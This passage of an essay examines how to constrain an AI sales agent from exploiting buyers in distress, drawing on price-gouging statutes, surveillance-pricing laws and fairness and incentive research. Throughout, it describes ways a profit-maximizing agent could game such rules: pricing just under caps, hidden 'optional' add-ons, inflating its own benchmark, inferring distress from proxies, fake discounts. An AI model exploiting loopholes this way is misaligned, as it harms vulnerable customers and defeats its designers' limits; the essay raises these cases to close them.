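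For an AI agent, the ordinary price plus documented extra costs seems the best default. The doubling test is too generous to serve as a price limit, since a seller charging $900 makes $600 instead of its usual $150. German judges use the test to identify deals so lopsided that the contract should be void. Telling an agent to quote a lower price is less drastic, so a designer can be stricter. The test is still useful to an auditor, who could investigate every sale above $855. Legislatures have set much lower percentage caps for declared emergencies. With any fixed limit, a designer also has to account for an agent that prices just beneath it.

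### When the comparison breaks down

Some things have no ordinary price. The only surviving spare part for an old boiler may have sold once in ten years, and a family photograph in a flooded storage unit may be worth thousands to one person and nothing to anyone else. The German exceptions for sentimental interest and difficult valuations address this problem but don't solve it. For such goods, cost plus a margin is probably the safest benchmark, because it doesn't depend on other sales. An agent could also make an ordinary pump look unique by selling it with a hose and a torch as an "emergency flood kit", so the specification should require the parts of a bundle to be priced separately.

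There may also be no competition at the moment of sale. The borrowers' side in *Darlehensvertrag* argued that there was no real competition in the kind of insurance sold with the loan. The court replied that a claimant must still compare the price with what most other suppliers charge for similar policies. On that approach, the absence of other pump sellers tonight does not justify ignoring yesterday's prices or those in the next town.

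Personalized prices cause a different problem, because there may be no price that most customers pay. Suppose an agent charges pond owners $450 and flooded homeowners $1,500. In a dry month, four of its five sales are to pond owners, so the median price is $450 and a doubling test allows prices up to $900. In a wet month, four of its five sales are to flooded homeowners, so the median is $1,500 and the same test allows prices up to $3,000. The benchmark therefore has to come from the agent's costs, the prices it offered before it began personalizing them, or the prices of sellers that charge everyone the same, rather than from the agent's own recent sales.

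Even a good price benchmark misses harm from a contract's other terms. OLG München's *Sittenwidrigkeit von „sale and rent back“-Verträgen über Kraftfahrzeuge* (2026), a Munich appeal court's decision, concerned a woman who sold her car for €3,000 and rented it back for 84 days from a company linked to the buyer. The judges valued the car at about €5,465 (€6,072 less 10% for repairs), which is 82% more than the price and just short of the 90% line. But she also owed €1,439.76 in rent and a €99 fee, so the deal would leave her with only €1,461.24 for the car. The rent was equivalent to interest of 16% a month on the money she had received. The court held the combined deal void, and a further appeal is pending.

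The borrowers in *Darlehensvertrag* had less success. Their loan covered €40,258.70 in cash and old debt and €10,572.90 for insurance. The court left the insurance out when comparing the loan with the market rate, because it was optional and could benefit both sides. Without it, the interest rate was 16.07%, only about 50% above market, and the court upheld the loan. An optimizing agent could exploit that distinction by selling the pump for $450 and persuading anxious callers to add a $600 "optional" protection plan.

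A price limit should therefore cover everything the buyer pays or gives up, as the Munich court's calculation did. This is harder when the buyer's loss under a term depends on what happens later. In *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company*, the buyer had reduced her debt to $164 before buying a stereo that raised it to $678. A clause in the store's contracts spread her payments across everything she had bought, so if she missed a payment on the stereo, she could lose furniture that she would otherwise have paid off. If she never missed a payment, she would lose nothing under the clause.

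An agent can estimate such costs, but only roughly. Suppose the pump costs $450 and the contract frees the seller from liability if the pump catches fire. If there is a 1% chance of a fire that does $50,000 of damage, the clause costs the buyer $500 on average. So the $450 pump is a worse deal than the same pump at $900 with full liability, although it would pass a test based only on price.

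## Price limits in declared emergencies

Price-gouging statutes come closer than unconscionability or duress to giving an agent a numerical limit before it quotes a price. For example, a programmer could turn much of California's Penal Code section 396 into code.

### California's limit as a program

For a pump seller, the text that FindLaw publishes comes down to six steps:

1. Check whether the President, the governor or a local official has declared an emergency.
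2. Check whether the law covers the item.
3. Find the price this seller charged immediately before the declaration, or before an earlier date if the declaration sets one. If the pump was on sale at the time, the seller may use its normal price.
4. Add 10%.
5. If the emergency has raised the seller's costs, work out whether they justify a higher price.
6. Stop after 30 days, or after 180 days for contractors doing repairs or emergency cleanup, unless officials extend the period.

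Steps 3 and 4 are easy for a seller with one price list. Step 1 is harder than it looks. The state lists the governor's declarations online, but the California Attorney General tells people to contact the city or county about local ones. The limit can also apply outside the disaster area. If a fire in San Diego County drives people to hotels in neighboring Imperial County, those hotels can't use the extra demand to raise their rates by more than 10%. A pump seller fifty miles from a flood therefore has to decide whether the flood is the reason people are calling. The statute sets no geographic boundary, and after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 a commentator raised the question in the title of National Law Review's *Has California Imposed Nationwide Price Controls?*

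Step 5 can produce several price limits. Suppose a flood pushes the wholesale price of a pump from $300 to $400. The seller may charge more than $495 if it can prove that its supplier's higher price caused its own increase, and if the new price is at most 10% above the sum of its cost and customary markup. If the customary markup is $150, the limit is $605. If it is 50% of cost, the limit is $660. If "directly attributable" means that the increase can't exceed the extra cost, the limit is only $550. An agent told to maximize profit within the law has a reason to prefer the reading that allows $660.

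California has since rewritten this step. GovBuddy's *SB 1365* reproduces an amendment that the governor signed on September 30, 2026, and that should take effect on January 1, 2027. In the new text, the ceiling of 10% over cost plus markup appears only in the clause about labor and materials for services. A seller of goods has to prove only that the supplier's higher costs caused the increase. This makes $550 the most natural answer for the pump, but it also removes the explicit ceiling for goods. An agent built with the 2026 text would be applying an outdated test within weeks.

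The Attorney General explains that landlords can't accept rent above the cap even if a tenant offers it. An AI agent therefore can't get around the cap by auctioning a vacant apartment to desperate families.

### New York and Texas

New York bans "unconscionably excessive" prices for vital goods and services during an abnormal disruption of the market. A court considers how extreme the increase is, whether the seller used unfair leverage or unconscionable means, or both. The New York Court of Appeals drew the same distinction in *People v. Two Wheel Corp* (1988), a case about portable generators. These two factors resemble substantive and procedural unconscionability, respectively.

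In January 2026, the state's Attorney General added rules that presume any price increase above 10% is a gross disparity, which is initial evidence of a violation (Ryan, *Understanding New York's New Price-Gouging Rules*, 2026). The seller can rebut this by showing that it made the same profit per sale as before, or that its costs rose for reasons outside its control. For the pump whose wholesale price rose to $400, keeping the same profit means charging $550. If a product didn't exist before the disruption, the rules compare it with a similar one.

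The rules are stricter for a seller with more than 30% of the market, because *any* price increase creates a presumption against the seller. An agent may not know whether a seller passes that threshold. A shop with the last pump in town has the whole market if only that town tonight counts, but a tiny share if the market is the whole state this year. The rules also forbid sellers to exploit consumers' lack of alternatives. That describes the $1,500 quote well, but the agent must still decide what counts as exploiting.

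Texas law sets no numerical limit on prices. Proskauer quotes its ban on selling necessities at an "exorbitant or excessive price" during a disaster. JD Supra's *Price Gouging Law in Texas* predicts that juries will decide case by case what that phrase means, and reports that no court had interpreted the provision when the article was published. The ban applies from the date of the disaster or of the declaration, whichever comes first, so a price quoted at nine in the evening can become illegal when the governor declares a disaster the next morning.

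| | California | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Declared emergency | Actual or imminent market disruption, often without a declaration | Disaster that the governor or President declares |
| Covered goods | Listed necessities | Vital and necessary goods and services | Listed goods or "another necessity" |
| Benchmark price | Seller's price just before the declaration | Seller's price before the disruption, or prices nearby | None |
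| Limit | 10% increase | No "unconscionably excessive" price; presumption above 10% | No "exorbitant or excessive" price |
| End | Usually 30 days; 180 for some contractors | When the disruption ends | 30 days after the declaration ends |
| Maximum civil penalty | $2,500 per violation | $25,000 per violation, or three times receipts if greater | $10,000 per violation |

The larger New York penalty makes gouging much less attractive to an agent that treats fines as a cost. With a $25,000 penalty, a $1,500 quote is more profitable on average than a $495 one only if the chance of enforcement is below about 3.9%, compared with about 29% in California.

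Enforcement may be rarer than that. New York received more than 3,000 complaints in late 2005 and brought 15 formal charges, according to R Street Institute's *New York’s Failed Economic Case for Price-Gouging Enforcement* (2025). R Street, a think tank that wants states to repeal these laws, takes the figures as a sign that real gouging is rare. Many complaints were probably about lawful prices, so the figures don't show how likely a gouger is to be caught.

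### Fires, eggs and Amazon

The Los Angeles fires began on January 7, 2025, and the governor declared an emergency the same day. Much of the enforcement that followed was about rent. Within weeks, the state's Attorney General had sent hundreds of warning letters to hotels and landlords. Prosecutors also charged a real estate agent with raising the rent on a house by 38% after a couple who had lost their home applied for it. In July, the Los Angeles City Attorney sued Airbnb, alleging illegal prices at 2,000 or more rentals.

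Price limits are easy to check for rental listings because anyone can compare the advertised rent before and after the fire. A pump seller that quotes prices by phone leaves no such record unless the law requires it to keep one. California's legislature also tried to make housing sites responsible through SB 36, which would have required them to remove certain listings during emergencies, according to BillTrack50. LegiScan's *CA SB36* records that the governor vetoed the bill in October 2025.

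Courts can apply a vague standard too slowly to guide an agent quoting prices during an emergency, as two pandemic cases show. Texas sued the egg producer Cal-Maine in April 2020, alleging that it had raised its prices by about 300%. A trial judge dismissed the case that August, and an appeal court revived it two years later. New York's case against Quality King, a wholesaler of Lysol spray, also failed at first, but the state won on appeal in 2022.

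Kentucky's price-gouging investigations raised the problem of sellers who set one price for the whole country. Its Attorney General reported that online sellers had marked up masks and hand sanitizer by nearly 2,000%, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court says Kentucky may enforce price gouging law against sellers* (2021). The Online Merchants Guild, a trade group, sued to protect Kentucky merchants who sold on Amazon. It relied on a constitutional doctrine that limits a state's power to control business beyond its borders, according to Justia's *Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron* (2021). Kentucky wanted to act only on sales by Kentucky merchants to Kentucky buyers. But Amazon didn't let merchants vary their prices by state or refuse to sell to particular states, so a limit in Kentucky would in practice lower the price everywhere.

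The trial judge stopped Kentucky's price-gouging investigations of Amazon sellers. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit let them resume because the national effect was "entirely dependent upon Amazon's independent decisionmaking" (quoted in Law360's *Ky. Price-Gouging Probes Of Amazon Sellers May Resume*, 2021). The ruling didn't decide whether any merchant had charged too much. Bloomberg Opinion's *Price Gouging Laws Create a Headache for Amazon* called the court's answers plausible but poorly suited to the internet.

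For an AI agent, the ruling means that a company can't avoid a state's price limit by choosing a sales channel that makes the limit inconvenient to follow. Suppose one state caps the pump's price at $495 and the seller wants to charge $600 everywhere else. If the seller uses a site that allows only a single national price, it has to charge everyone $495 or leave the site. On the seller's own website, the agent could apply each state's limit separately, a task that is easy for software even though a person would find it tedious.

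### Uber's formula

In July 2014, New York's Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman, reached an agreement with Uber to limit its automated "surge pricing", which raises fares when there are too few drivers to meet demand. Uber had been accused of price gouging after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, as Snyder recounts in *Emergency in New York?* (2014).

Under the agreement, Uber's prices during an abnormal disruption of the market must stay within the range it charged in the preceding 60 days, excluding the three highest prices (Associated Press, *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber*, 2014). VentureBeat's *Under legal pressure, Uber moves to cap its prices during emergencies* describes these as the prices from the three most expensive days, not counting emergencies. If the highest fares on the four most expensive days were 6, 5, 4 and 3.5 times the normal rate, the emergency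 cap would be 3.5 times the normal rate.

Uber extended a similar policy to the rest of the United States and promised to give its commission (20% at the time) on rides during these emergencies to the American Red Cross. This is clever because drivers still earn more for going out in a storm, while the company that sets the price gains nothing from the surge.

The cap held down fares in later storms. In January 2015, Uber limited fares to 2.8 times the base rate, according to Mediaite's *NYC Brokers Deal with Uber to Cap Surge Pricing, Warns Other Companies*. Surges on other busy nights had reached nine times the normal rate. A $20 ride could therefore cost up to $56 in the storm, but might have cost $180 without the cap. In the January 2016 blizzard, Digital Trends reports, the cap was 3.5 times the normal rate for the cheaper UberX service and 2.8 times for Uber Black.

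The trigger worked less well, because New York's governor had issued a travel warning before the 2016 blizzard but had not declared an emergency. The Verge's *Uber blizzard surge pricing cap agreement nyc* describes Uber waiting for Schneiderman to say whether the weather was bad enough to trigger the cap. Forecasts can at least give officials time to decide before a storm, which they don't have before a shooting. After the one on the Brooklyn subway in April 2022, Uber turned off surge pricing nearby, capped fares across the city and offered refunds for unintended charges, so some riders had paid too much before the cap took effect.

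An optimizing agent could also raise its own price cap. If the pump seller used Uber's formula, it could charge one burst-pipe customer $1,500 on each of four nights in the same two months. Excluding the three highest prices would still leave one at $1,500, which would become the cap when the river flooded. The median price is harder to manipulate because the seller would have to overcharge more than half of its customers. R Street reports that New York proposed a median benchmark in 2025, and objects that the benchmark penalizes sellers whose prices respond quickly to market changes.

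### Whether limits cause shortages

Most economists who oppose these laws believe the laws hurt consumers. High prices discourage people from buying more than they need and give sellers a reason to bring in extra stock. R Street's best example is Chazy Hardware, a shop in northern New York that had one generator when an ice storm cut the power in January 1998. It found 54 more in Vermont and sent a truck for them. It sold 40 in advance at its ordinary markup and put the whole cost of the trip on the other 14. The state sued, arguing that the shop should have spread the cost across all its sales that weekend.

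The disagreement was about how to allocate the cost of the trip, which an agent's specification also has to settle. If the trip cost $2,700, spreading it over 54 generators would add $50 to each price, and putting it all on the last 14 would add about $193. Averaging seems fairer to the later buyers, though it's hard to do once the shop has sold most of the generators. California law might be even stricter with such a shop. For goods, the statute mentions only extra costs that the supplier imposes, which may exclude the cost of the shop's own truck and driver. The Attorney General's summary is broader and includes labor and materials needed to provide a good.

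Evidence on a larger scale is mixed:

- Timothy Beatty, Gabriel Lade and Jay Shimshack studied gas stations during several hurricanes. In R Street's account, average retail margins often fell after landfall, and extreme price increases were rare and brief.
- Daniel Scheitrum, Aleks Schaefer and Tina Saitone found that grocers froze egg prices during the pandemic while wholesale costs rose. R Street reports that many cut promotions, rationed eggs or left shelves empty.
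- David Montgomery, Robert Baron and Mary Weisskopf simulated a federal price-gouging law after Hurricane Katrina and estimated that it would have added nearly $3 billion to the economic harm.
- Luis Cabral and Lei Xu studied masks on Amazon in early 2020. Prices for 3M masks averaged 2.72 times what Amazon had charged in 2019, and sellers who entered the market after the pandemic began charged about twice as much as established ones.
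- Rik Chakraborti and Gavin Roberts compared American counties during the pandemic and found that price-gouging rules increased visits to stores, presumably because shoppers had to search harder for scarce goods.

The gas station results could mean that the laws are unnecessary or that they work, since fear of prosecution may be one reason margins fell. The egg study is stronger evidence of harm, because sellers held prices down even when their costs had risen. But many statutes allow sellers to pass on higher costs, so grocers may have held prices down partly because they didn't trust that exception. An agent that can calculate the permitted price and save its invoices should be more likely to use it. New York's staff criticized the Katrina simulation for assuming simple price controls, which would hold prices down more tightly than a law with a cost exception.

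Early on New Year's Day 2015, Uber's surge pricing system failed in New York for 26 minutes. Jonathan Hall, Cory Kendrick and Chris Nosko reported in *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (2015) that fewer than 25% of ride requests led to a completed trip during the failure. Uber had an interest in this result, and a holiday crowd doesn't show what a cap of 2.8 or 3.5 times the normal fare would do. Still, removing all price increases clearly does some harm when a service has too few drivers.

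These studies give little evidence about which households end up with scarce goods. If high prices bring in twice as many generators but only rich people can buy them, economists who measure total benefit may approve even though poorer households still go without.

### If refusing is allowed, why not overcharging?

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski argued in "The Ethics of Price Gouging" (2008) that most moral criticism of gouging is mistaken. One of his main arguments applies to the pump. Suppose the seller has no duty to sell it. If the seller refuses, the buyer's basement is ruined. If the seller charges $1,400, the buyer is $100 better off than with no pump, and the seller makes $1,100. According to this argument, the sale can't be worse than the refusal, because it helps both of them.

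Alan Wertheimer called the idea behind this argument the nonworseness claim. Under this claim, if someone may refuse to deal, a voluntary deal that benefits both sides and harms nobody else can't be more wrong than refusing. Anyone who thinks the $1,400 price is wrong has to reject part of the argument. Dagan and Dorfman can reject the assumption that refusing is allowed, because they recognize a modest duty to rescue.

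Mikhail Valdman offers another reply in "A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation" (2009). He imagines a hiker with a deadly snakebite who meets someone carrying the antidote, which normally costs $10, but the owner demands $20,000. Valdman argues that people have a duty not to extract excessive benefits from those who can't reasonably refuse their offers. This duty concerns the terms of a deal, so a seller can breach it even if they had no duty to sell. Similarly, a landlord may be free to leave a spare room empty but not to charge Black tenants double for it.

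Valdman's account gives a designer a reason to limit the price even without a duty to sell. But it has an uncomfortable result. On this account, the pump owner who gets up and charges $1,400 does wrong while the one who stays in bed does not, even though the buyer prefers paying that price to having no sale. An agent given the duty about prices would therefore also need the ban on turning away distressed callers.

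In his reply, "What's the Matter with Price Gouging?" (2009), Jeremy Snyder argues that gouging fails to respect people as equals when it undermines fair access to things they need. Suppose two homeowners have flooding basements and only one pump is available. One can pay $1,500 and the other only $600. If the pump is priced at $1,500, the second homeowner can't buy it. At $495, it goes to whoever calls first, so both at least have a chance.

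Zwolinski answered that critics have to compare markets with realistic alternatives. Selling to the first caller may favor people with a working phone, and a low price may let one person buy ten pumps. An agent can address the second problem by selling one pump per household, but it can't easily find out which household needs a pump more.

The nonworseness claim is also a weaker objection to a price cap in practice than it first seems. It compares a high price with no sale, but a shop that already has a pump in stock would usually rather sell it for $495 than keep it. The comparison fits Chazy Hardware much better, because nobody would have had those 54 generators if the shop hadn't brought them in. This suggests a strict price limit on stock the seller already has, with a generous allowance for the cost and risk of bringing in more.

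### Outside the limits

No official declaration covers the customer with a burst pipe. To protect that customer, a designer could keep California's benchmark and cost exception but apply the limit when the buyer lacks a reasonable alternative, instead of when officials declare an emergency. The agent would then have to judge whether the buyer is in distress, a judgment the legislature avoided by relying on officials.

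Some large emergencies don't qualify either. In 2026, during a war with Iran, two California senators pointed out that section 396 doesn't expressly cover wars, according to the California State Senate's *Senators Announce Legislation to Bring Down Gas Prices*. They proposed SB 493, which would have let the governor or President declare an emergency because of a war. The price limits would have applied only to goods whose price increases the Attorney General had linked to that war. The bill failed, according to the California Apartment Association, which opposed it as too broad.

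Coverage can also depend on how a seller describes what it is selling. In May 2026, Cal OES's *Price Gouging* still listed Los Angeles under the 180-day protection for the storms of late December 2025, which covers contractors' repair and cleanup services. It listed no current 30-day protection for goods there. If a contractor charged $600 to pump out a basement before the storms, the cap on that job was $660, but an agent could have offered to sell the homeowner a pump for $1,500 instead.

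Finally, an agent can raise its price before the limit takes effect. Suppose it reads a storm forecast on Monday and starts charging $1,500 on Tuesday, and the governor declares an emergency on Wednesday. If officials use Tuesday's price as the benchmark, the cap is $1,650. California lets a declaration set an earlier benchmark date, but officials have to remember to set one. New York's law is better on this point because it covers disruptions that are "imminently threatened" and uses the price from before the disruption began. An agent's specification can go further by using the price from before the storm was first forecast.

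## Forbidding the agent to use what it infers

Price-gouging laws don't help a homeowner whose pipe bursts on an ordinary day. Surveillance-pricing laws might, because they apply all year. Surveillance pricing means setting a person's price using data about that person. These laws restrict how sellers use the data but set no maximum price. Under a ban that covered pumps, the agent could charge any price, as long as the caller's flooded basement didn't affect it.

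### The surveillance-pricing laws of 2026

Maryland and Connecticut were the first states to restrict surveillance pricing, and New Jersey followed in July, according to EPIC's *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban with Private Right of Action* (2026). The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) forbids sellers from varying grocery prices "based, in whole or in part, on personal data", meaning information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable consumer. Its definition of surveillance pricing includes data "derived, or inferred from other data". This matters for AI agents because they seldom have a record of someone's distress and usually have to infer it. A seller can violate the ban without knowledge or intent, but the Attorney General can claim damages only for violations that are at least negligent.

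Sellers in New Jersey may still charge for the reasonable costs of supplying different customers, but they may not change a price more than once in 24 hours. If the act covered pumps, a seller that added $80 for the night driver at ten and removed it at six would break that limit by changing the price twice. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries* (2026) sets out the penalties and notes that the original bill covered goods and services generally. New Jersey is also the first state to let consumers enforce such a ban themselves, including through class actions, according to Skadden (2026).

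Seattle's law covers chatbot conversations, which an AI seller is especially likely to have. Lynch (2026), in *Seattle Mayor Wilson signs first-of-its-kind grocery pricing law*, reports that large grocery retailers may not use them to manipulate prices. Consumer Reports' *Seattle City Council votes to ban surveillance pricing in sale of groceries* also lists inferences about income, family size and health. According to the Seattle Mayor's Office's *What Seattle Is Doing to Support Fair & Transparent Grocery Pricing* (2026), the August proposal covered everything sold in grocery stores over 10,000 square feet. It would have protected someone buying a pump at a big supermarket but not at a hardware store. GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores* reports that the draft also let shoppers sue over an individual price even if they didn't buy the item, which would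 help a pond owner who is quoted $1,500 and hangs up.

New York City's measure fits the pump best because it covers goods and services generally, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes the data the measure covers, and *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes its exceptions.

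| | New Jersey | Seattle | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed July 23, 2026; takes effect August 1, 2027 | Signed October 5, 2026 | Council approved it 44–5 on November 12, 2026 |
| Data | Anything linkable to a consumer, including inferences | Includes employment status, browsing history and chatbot conversations | Includes demographics, credit, browsing and purchase history |
| Goods | Groceries and household items such as cleaners and pet food | Groceries and other essentials at large retailers | Goods and services |
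| Permitted discounts | Public discounts for broad groups; opt-in loyalty programs | Coupons; open discounts for groups such as seniors; loyalty programs | Genuine, transparent discounts; loyalty programs |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000, then $20,000 for later offenses | $3,000, then $10,000, in the August draft | $1,000 per violation |

New York City's fine may be too small to deter the pump seller. After a $1,000 fine, the seller still makes a $200 profit on a $1,500 sale, compared with $150 at the ordinary price. Unless it also has to refund the buyer, the seller earns more by overcharging, even if the city catches it every time.

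New York State's legislature passed its own ban in June and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*). She had still not signed it by November 13, according to Smalley, and advocates feared she would weaken it. CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline* described a last attempt to pass a ban in August. That attempt seems to have failed, since Smalley names only New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland as states with such laws. Another New Jersey bill would cover airlines, large online retailers, ticket brokers and ride-share companies, whose customers are more likely than grocery shoppers to be in a hurry.

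### Disclosure instead of a ban

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has proposed a weaker approach. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) concerns markets where people expect everyone to see the same price. A business that personalizes prices in such a market should clearly disclose this and explain the basis for it, according to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency has no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances. The commissioners approved the draft 2–0 in August and took comments until September 25, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026).

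Willkie's *FTC seeks public comment on its proposed policy on personalized pricing* (2026) says the draft expresses concern about prices based on estimates of how much a person is willing to pay. The pump seller relies on such an estimate. But disclosure mainly helps people who can shop elsewhere. An agent could tell the flooded caller that the pump costs $1,500 because the basement is flooding, and the caller would still have to pay. Consumer Reports objects more broadly, in Novak's *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'* (2026), that shoppers shouldn't have to read a detailed disclosure for every item to avoid a higher price.

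### Deleting distress from the data

A designer can state the ban as a condition on the agent's behavior: its terms must stay the same if only the counterparty's distress changes. Let *T* be the terms the agent offers, *u* everything about the caller that doesn't depend on distress, and *c* the seller's costs. For every caller and every level of costs, the rule is:

*T*(*u*, *c*, flooded) = *T*(*u*, *c*, dry)

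The terms include delivery times, warranties and the choice of pumps. If they included only price, the agent could keep the price of each pump fixed and offer flooded callers only its most expensive model. The rule is narrower than a surveillance-pricing law in one way, because it allows the agent to charge a pond enthusiast more for being rich.

Deleting any record of distress from the agent's data is rarely enough to follow the rule, because the agent can use proxies, which are permitted pieces of data that reveal a forbidden one. Suppose one caller in ten has a flooded basement. Compared with other callers, flooded callers are twice as likely to call after ten at night, twice as likely to call during heavy rain, and 1.5 times as likely to use short sentences. If these clues are otherwise unrelated, a caller who shows all three has a 40% chance of being flooded. The agent then earns $480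 on average by quoting $1,500, compared with $150 by quoting $450. Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment suggests that editing the conversation wouldn't help much either, since removing the revealing phrases barely affected the seller's guesses.

A phone's battery level can also be a proxy. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-share app charged people more when their batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. But Smalley describes the public evidence of surveillance pricing as limited, and price differences alone don't prove it. Consumer Reports had nearly 400 people shop for the same basket on Instacart and found that prices for some products differed by up to 23%. GeekWire explains that the differences came from randomized experiments, not individual profiles.

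### What would have happened without the flood

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposes a stricter test to prevent discrimination by race or sex. A prediction passes if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group and had everything that group membership affects changed too. For the pump, this means imagining the caller without the flood, and so without the panicked phrasing it caused.

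Their work shows that deleting a variable can cause unfairness. In one example, aggressive drivers tend to like red cars and to have more accidents. Members of one racial group also tend to like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car color alone overcharges that group, but it could correct for this if it also knew each driver's race.

The same thing could happen to flooded callers. Suppose the pump seller adds a charge for people who seem likely to cancel, and abrupt callers cancel more often. Flooded callers are abrupt because they are panicking, so they pay the charge even though they are no more likely to cancel. An agent can remove the charge only if it is allowed to take the flood into account, and a law against using personal data in any part of the price may forbid that.

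However, full counterfactual fairness would rule out some reasonable charges. If a flood makes someone call at night, when the driver costs $80 more, the agent could not charge the extra $80, because without the flood the same person might have called at noon. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) lets the designer name variables whose influence is acceptable. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) applies the test only to the causal paths that the designer considers unfair. The flood may then raise the price by making the driver more expensive, but not by making the agent think the caller is desperate.

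Counterfactual fairness also wouldn't stop an agent from raising the pump's price when it rains. Kusner and colleagues showed that a prediction always passes if it uses only facts that the protected trait doesn't affect. An agent that charges everyone $1,500 on wet nights, when basements flood, and $450 on dry ones passes because a flooded basement doesn't affect the weather. It would probably also comply with the surveillance-pricing laws, since the weather isn't data about an identifiable person.

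### Removing the reward for distress

Another approach is to change what the agent gains from distress. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method in which the designer marks part of the world as "delicate" and rewards the agent only for results that don't come from influencing that part. For example, a video recommender might get more clicks by making its users' opinions more extreme. If the designer marks those opinions as delicate, the recommender gets no credit for the extra clicks. It may still change opinions by accident, but it has no incentive to. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward and colleagues, 2023) later built on this method to reduce deception by AI agents.

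If the pump buyer's alternatives are delicate, the agent gains nothing by keeping a caller on the phone until the hardware store closes. But it can still profit from a flood it did not cause. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an incentive to control something from an incentive to respond to it. The method removes the incentive to control the buyer's alternatives, but the designer also needs to remove the incentive to respond to the buyer's distress.

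One way to do this is to score each practice sale as if the flood hadn't raised the buyer's reservation price. A $1,500 sale to a flooded buyer then scores nothing, because an ordinary buyer would have refused, while a $450 sale scores $150. The agent then has no reason to look for signs of a flood in the caller's phrasing, the time of the call or the weather, so this also closes the gap in counterfactual fairness.

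The designer should use the reservation price of an ordinary pump buyer, who would pay up to $450. Many homeowners with flooded basements have no pond and would never otherwise buy a pump. If the score depends on what they themselves would have paid without the flood, the agent gets nothing for serving them and may learn to end their calls.

### When hiding the flood helps

Suppose a ban on using information works perfectly, so the agent can't tell flooded callers from pond owners and has to quote everyone the same price. If 10 of its next 100 callers are flooded, it makes $15,000 by charging $450 and $12,000 by charging $1,500. It chooses $450, so each flooded caller pays $1,050 less than if the agent could identify them.

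If 30 of the 100 callers are flooded, the agent earns more by charging everyone $1,500. The ban then saves the flooded callers nothing, and it leaves the 70 pond owners without the pumps they would otherwise have bought for $450 each.

The agent switches to the higher price when more than 12.5% of callers are flooded. A ban on using information therefore works best when distress is rare, which is when price-gouging laws are least likely to apply. It protects a homeowner whose pipe bursts on a dry day but can fail completely in a regional flood. A price cap can apply then if officials declare an emergency. If they don't, neither kind of law stops the agent from charging everyone $1,500, so the agent's specification still needs its own price limit.

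### When the buyer mentions the flood

Data bans are easier to apply to a website that buys browsing histories than to an agent that talks to people. Someone calling to buy a pump for a flooded basement will probably mention the flood straight away, and the agent needs to know about it because a pond pump may be too weak and delivery on Thursday may be too late.

The designer could split the agent into two parts. The first would talk to the caller, choose a pump and a delivery time, and pass only those choices to the second, which would set the price. A request for delivery tonight still suggests an emergency, so the second part should use the delivery time only to look up the cost of the driver. The first part also needs limits, or it could recommend an unnecessarily expensive pump to anyone who sounds desperate.

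### Allowing only favorable treatment

A rule that requires identical terms also stops the agent from helping people in distress. Suppose the seller has one van, a pond owner calls at 8:50, and a homeowner with a flooding basement calls at 9:00. If the flood can't affect the delivery time, the pond owner gets the first delivery. Surveillance-pricing laws don't regulate delivery order, but they can restrict discounts. If New Jersey's act covered pumps, a published discount for everyone with a flooded home might qualify as a discount for a broad group, but an unadvertised $50 reduction for one desperate caller probably wouldn't.

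Trade groups mainly argue that shoppers would lose discounts under the bans. NetChoice, which represents internet businesses, told New Jersey's lawmakers that their bill would ban tools that help retailers lower prices and would threaten loyalty programs. Opponents of a similar bill in Washington State testified that digital coupons save the average household over $1,400 a year, including $300 on groceries, according to the state Senate's *Senate Bill Report*. The laws in New Jersey and Seattle explicitly permit many coupons and loyalty programs, so these savings wouldn't simply disappear. The industry's stronger argument is that stores may stop offering lawful discounts because they fear lawsuits, as Drew Ambrogi of Chamber of Progress, another trade group, told GeekWire.

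Industry groups asked Seattle to ban personalized price increases but allow personalized reductions. A similar rule for the pump seller would require it to offer a flooded caller terms at least as good as it would offer the same caller without the flood. The seller could then send the van to the flooded basement first, or charge $400 instead of $450, but it couldn't charge $1,500 because of the flood.

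Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports objects that retailers would inflate their list prices and then offer each person a different discount. Consumer Reports found that Uber and Lyft regularly advertised discounts from what seemed to be inflated original prices. The pump seller could similarly set a list price of $1,500 and give pond owners a $1,050 "garden discount". A rule that compares each quote with the list price would allow this, because the agent only ever lowers the price. The specification should instead compare each quote with what the same caller would have paid without the flood. That rule would forbid the scheme, because the flooded caller pays $1,050 more.

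A one-sided rule is harder to apply when an offer is better in one way and worse in another. The agent might offer flooded callers delivery within the hour for an extra $500 and call this favorable treatment. To prevent this, the rule should apply to each term separately and let the agent charge for faster delivery only what it costs, such as the $80 for the driver.

Priority delivery, like a special discount, gives pond owners a reason to falsely claim a flood, and people with real floods may have to wait behind them. But priority is less risky than a discount, because a pond owner gains little by getting a pump tonight instead of tomorrow, while a homeowner could lose a basement by waiting.

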